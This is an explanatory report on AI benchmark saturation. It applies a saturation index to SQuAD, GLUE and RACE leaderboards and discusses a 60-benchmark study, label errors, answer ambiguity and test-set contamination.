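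In a May 2024 copy of Stanford's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, the top five exact match (EM) scores range from 90.679 to 90.939, a gap of 0.26 points, or 23 of the 8,862 questions. If s is the score as a fraction, s(1 − s) is 0.0824 for the highest of the five and 0.0845 for the lowest, which add up to 0.1669.

- With m = √8,862 = 94.1, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1669 / 94.1) = 0.0421. R is 0.0026 / 0.0421 = 0.06, and S is 0.996.
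- With m = 8,862, the standard error is √(0.1669 / 8,862) = 0.0043. R is 0.60, and S is 0.70.

With the default, SQuAD 2.0 falls near the top of the "very high" range. With the full n, it falls in the "moderate" range, but it would be "high" if the two systems' scores were one question closer.

The choice matters even more for other scores on the same leaderboard page: those for SQuAD 2.0 on 20 March 2019, the day a model first passed the human baseline, and those for SQuAD 1.1, which has 9,533 questions.

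| Leaderboard | Best EM | Fifth-best EM | S with √n | S with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, March 2019 | 87.147 | 85.150 | 0.85 (high) | 0.00 (very low) |
| SQuAD 2.0, May 2024 | 90.939 | 90.679 | 0.996 (very high) | 0.70 (moderate) |
| SQuAD 1.1, May 2024 | 90.622 | 89.646 | 0.95 (very high) | 0.006 (very low) |

By the default, SQuAD 2.0 was already highly saturated in March 2019, when the best system was still 336 questions behind the final leader. The final leader's 4.1-point advantage over the 2019 RoBERTa entry, a difference of 365 questions, also counts as within the noise under the default. The default is therefore a poor guide to whether one large benchmark can separate particular models.

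The labels don't suit the full n either. If five equally good systems made unrelated errors, chance would spread their scores by an average of about 1.65 standard errors of the difference. An R of 1.65 gives an S of 0.07, which counts as low saturation even though the systems are equal. R itself is more informative. On SQuAD 2.0 it was 3.9 in March 2019 and 0.60 in 2024, so the top systems were distinguishable in 2019 but not in 2024.

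The top five scores are close partly because Ricoh and Qianxin each have two entries among them, and two versions of one team's system tend to score alike. If only each team's best entry counts, the fifth score is 90.578, R rises to 0.83, and S with the full n falls to 0.50.

### Systems that answer the same questions

Adding the two variances in step 2 is correct only if the systems' errors are uncorrelated. But all the systems answer the same questions, and several are likely to get the same confusing or mislabeled question wrong. These shared errors make the difference between two scores less noisy than the formula implies, so the index overstates saturation.

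A paired comparison solves this by ignoring the questions that both systems get right or both get wrong. If b is the number that only the first system gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the difference in standard errors is approximately

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

On SQuAD 2.0, the first system's lead over the fifth, b − c, is 23 questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 1,480 questions, and z would be 0.60, the same as R. If they disagreed on only 400, z would be 1.15. With 137 or fewer disagreements, z would exceed 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The leaderboard's totals are therefore not enough to tell whether the lead is noise or a real difference.

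GLUE's overall score gives equal weight to QQP, which has 391,000 test questions, and WNLI, which has 146, so it is unclear what value of n to use. CoLA's Matthews correlation isn't an average over questions, so step 1 doesn't apply to it. A meaningful index for GLUE would need a separate estimate of the noise in each task.

RACE is scored by simple accuracy, but its saturation is hard to judge because estimates of its ceiling differ. The two best results in the archived table, 91.4 and 90.9, are about 0.9 standard errors apart on its nearly 5,000 questions. Both are above Berzak and colleagues' ceiling estimate of 88.8 and below Lai and colleagues' 94.5. By the lower estimate, RACE meets both conditions for saturation, at least for those two systems.

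SQuAD 2.0's top F1 of 93.2 is also within the range of 93 to 98 that a perfect reader might score given the dataset's label errors. But the flat scores since 2021 are not good evidence of a ceiling, because few teams were still trying. The leaderboard gained only nine entries between the leading one in June 2021 and the end of September 2023, compared with dozens in 2019 alone. The best of the nine had an EM of 90.420, and the last three were variants of RoBERTa.

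### What goes with saturation across 60 benchmarks

To choose their benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues read 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They found 190 benchmarks and kept only those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboard data. They then added a few more from highly cited papers and from searches for under-represented types, such as multilingual tests.

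Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, but that count depends on the default setting, m = √n. Raising m to the full n left only 11 of the 60 in the same bin. The other 49 must have moved to lower bins, because a larger m can only lower S. The ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The study is therefore stronger evidence of how the benchmarks compare in saturation than of how many are saturated.

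Two properties went most consistently with saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and those with more test questions were less so.

Part of the effect of test size comes from how the index is calculated. If a test with the same five scores had 16 times as many questions, its default standard error would be half as large, R would double, and an S of 0.90 would fall to 0.66. Larger tests separate models better, but the correlation doesn't show that models converge more slowly on them.

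Akhtar and colleagues attribute the effect of age to exposure, meaning that developers repeatedly optimize their models for the same fixed test. Age also matters because models have improved in general, so a benchmark that was difficult for the models of 2018 is easier for current ones. Scores from a single point in time can't separate these explanations. On SQuAD 1.1, Miller and colleagues found that models improved on new Wikipedia questions almost as much as on the old test, so optimization for the particular test questions can't be the main cause of the gains on that benchmark.

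Several common safeguards had no clear effect:

- **Private test sets** were about as saturated as public ones, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a useful effect.
- **Free-form answers** did no better than multiple choice, in a comparison of 31 benchmarks with 28.
- **Multilingual tests** were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

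According to the abstract, benchmarks with expert-written questions also resist saturation better. That comparison is less certain, because the groups differ in age and the joint statistical model found consistent effects only for age and test size. The model explains 88% of the variation in the index, but it uses nine kinds of property and only 60 benchmarks, so it may fit other benchmarks less well.

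The leaderboards are another weakness because many are out of date or leave out new models, and different sites score the same benchmark in different ways. A cluster of similar scores may mean only that nobody has submitted a better model.

Some recent benchmarks still separated the top models well. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 test of expert knowledge, had an index of only 0.22. But models can improve as quickly on newer tests as they did on SQuAD 2.0. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 38.8% when the test came out in November 2023 and 87.7% in the scores that Akhtar and colleagues collected about two years later. Models had eliminated about 80% of the initial errors, similar to the 79% of missing F1 points they gained on SQuAD 2.0 in its first 22 months.

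### Hard questions, ambiguous questions and wrong answers

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain saturation at the level of single questions. In their model, a question's power to separate the leading models is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models and z, from 0 to 1, is how far developers or models already know the question. The function φ peaks when difficulty and ability match. "What causes precipitation to fall?" once separated reading systems, but when every leading system gets it right, it adds nothing to the comparison. A question that no system can answer adds nothing either.

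As models improve, the useful questions are increasingly the hardest ones. Esposito and Zhang argue that these are also the most expensive to replace, because few experts can write them. They support this with pay data for more than 1,000 professionals on the hiring platform micro1. The premium over a person's pay in their main job was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This fits their argument, but the data come from one company and cover AI training and evaluation work in general, so they don't show the cost of writing benchmark questions.

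The explanation also fits GLUE, SQuAD and RACE less well than it fits expert exams. Crowdworkers wrote most of the SQuAD questions, and many of the questions that models still miss may be faulty rather than difficult. In the model, a question with a wrong stored answer looks extremely hard because good systems keep getting marked wrong on it. Better reading won't help a system match the stored answer, though predicting the annotators' mistakes might. Akhtar and colleagues mention a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions.

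Repairing labels can therefore restore headroom without any new expert questions, as it did when Nie and colleagues relabelled the contested MNLI pairs.

Even perfect labels would leave some questions ambiguous. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves an upper limit on how much any model's output can reveal about the right answer. If X is the input and Y is the target answer, the limit is

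R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before reading the input, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after reading it. (R* is unrelated to the R in the saturation index.) Suppose a task has three equally common labels, and readers agree completely on three quarters of the questions and split evenly between two labels on the rest. Then H(Y) is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, H(Y | X) is 0.25 bits, and R* is 0.84. The best possible accuracy is 87.5%, because a perfect reader can only guess on the split questions. Ambiguity lowers both R* and the best possible accuracy, but R* is not a score ceiling.

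Majumdar attributes part of the gap below 1 to missing information and the rest to real differences of interpretation. A longer passage might supply a missing date, for example, but more text might not resolve a disagreement over whether someone gliding under a parachute is "falling to safety".

To look for such limits in practice, Majumdar applied the index from Akhtar and colleagues to benchmarks in four areas. On highly saturated mathematics benchmarks, where a program can check the answers, the best scores were nearly perfect. Scores levelled off well below 100% on Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering benchmarks with more ambiguous questions. All but one of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, and most of these had top scores well below the maximum.

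The theory predicts this pattern, but stagnation would produce it too, since old leaderboards with few recent entries can look flat at a low score. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how much people disagree on each benchmark's questions, as Nie and colleagues did for MNLI.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes a different approach to saturated tests, placing models and about 40 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two, so an old benchmark can still help rank weaker models even when the best ones all score near its ceiling.

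### Testing current models on public questions

The 60-benchmark study includes GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and RACE, which suggests that they remain in use. Developers may no longer report all three, however, because some of the 60 benchmarks came from literature searches and the developer reports go back to early 2022.

A prompted general-purpose model is also hard to compare with the fine-tuned systems on the old leaderboards. If it correctly answers "Gravity causes precipitation to fall" where the reference is "gravity", it scores 0 on exact match and 0.33 on F1. A fine-tuned model has learned to give only the one word. Telling the prompted model to copy the shortest possible phrase would help, but its score would then depend partly on the prompt. Scores on QQP would also depend partly on the prompt, because no short instruction fully captures Quora's rule for duplicate questions.

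The test questions may also be in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Developers train general-purpose models on huge collections of web text, which can include copies of benchmark questions and answers. A model that has memorized an answer can score well without reading the passage. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues (2024) that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. They also cite work in which GPT-4 and Claude could fill in missing parts of real test questions accurately enough to suggest that the questions were in their training data.

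Of the three benchmarks, RACE is the most exposed to the risk that models have memorized the answers, because its test answers are public. GLUE's test labels are hidden, but its tasks come from existing datasets, so some labels may be available elsewhere. SQuAD 2.0's test set is private, so researchers who can't submit a closed commercial model to Stanford have to use the development set, whose answers have been public since 2018. A high score on that set could come from reading the passages, remembering the answers, or both.

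Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the questions in use secret while publishing how researchers write, check and retire them. Secrecy makes a high score more trustworthy, but it can't stop several models from earning the same high score honestly, which is consistent with the finding that private test sets don't prevent saturation. SQuAD 2.0 had a private test set and a public procedure from the start, and the scores of its top systems still converged.

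The best check for contamination is to write new questions in the same way as the old ones and compare the scores, as Miller and colleagues did for SQuAD 1.1. If a model does much worse on new questions of equal difficulty, memorization is a likely reason. They found no such drop in the fine-tuned systems they tested, but models trained years later on a much larger part of the web need to be tested separately.
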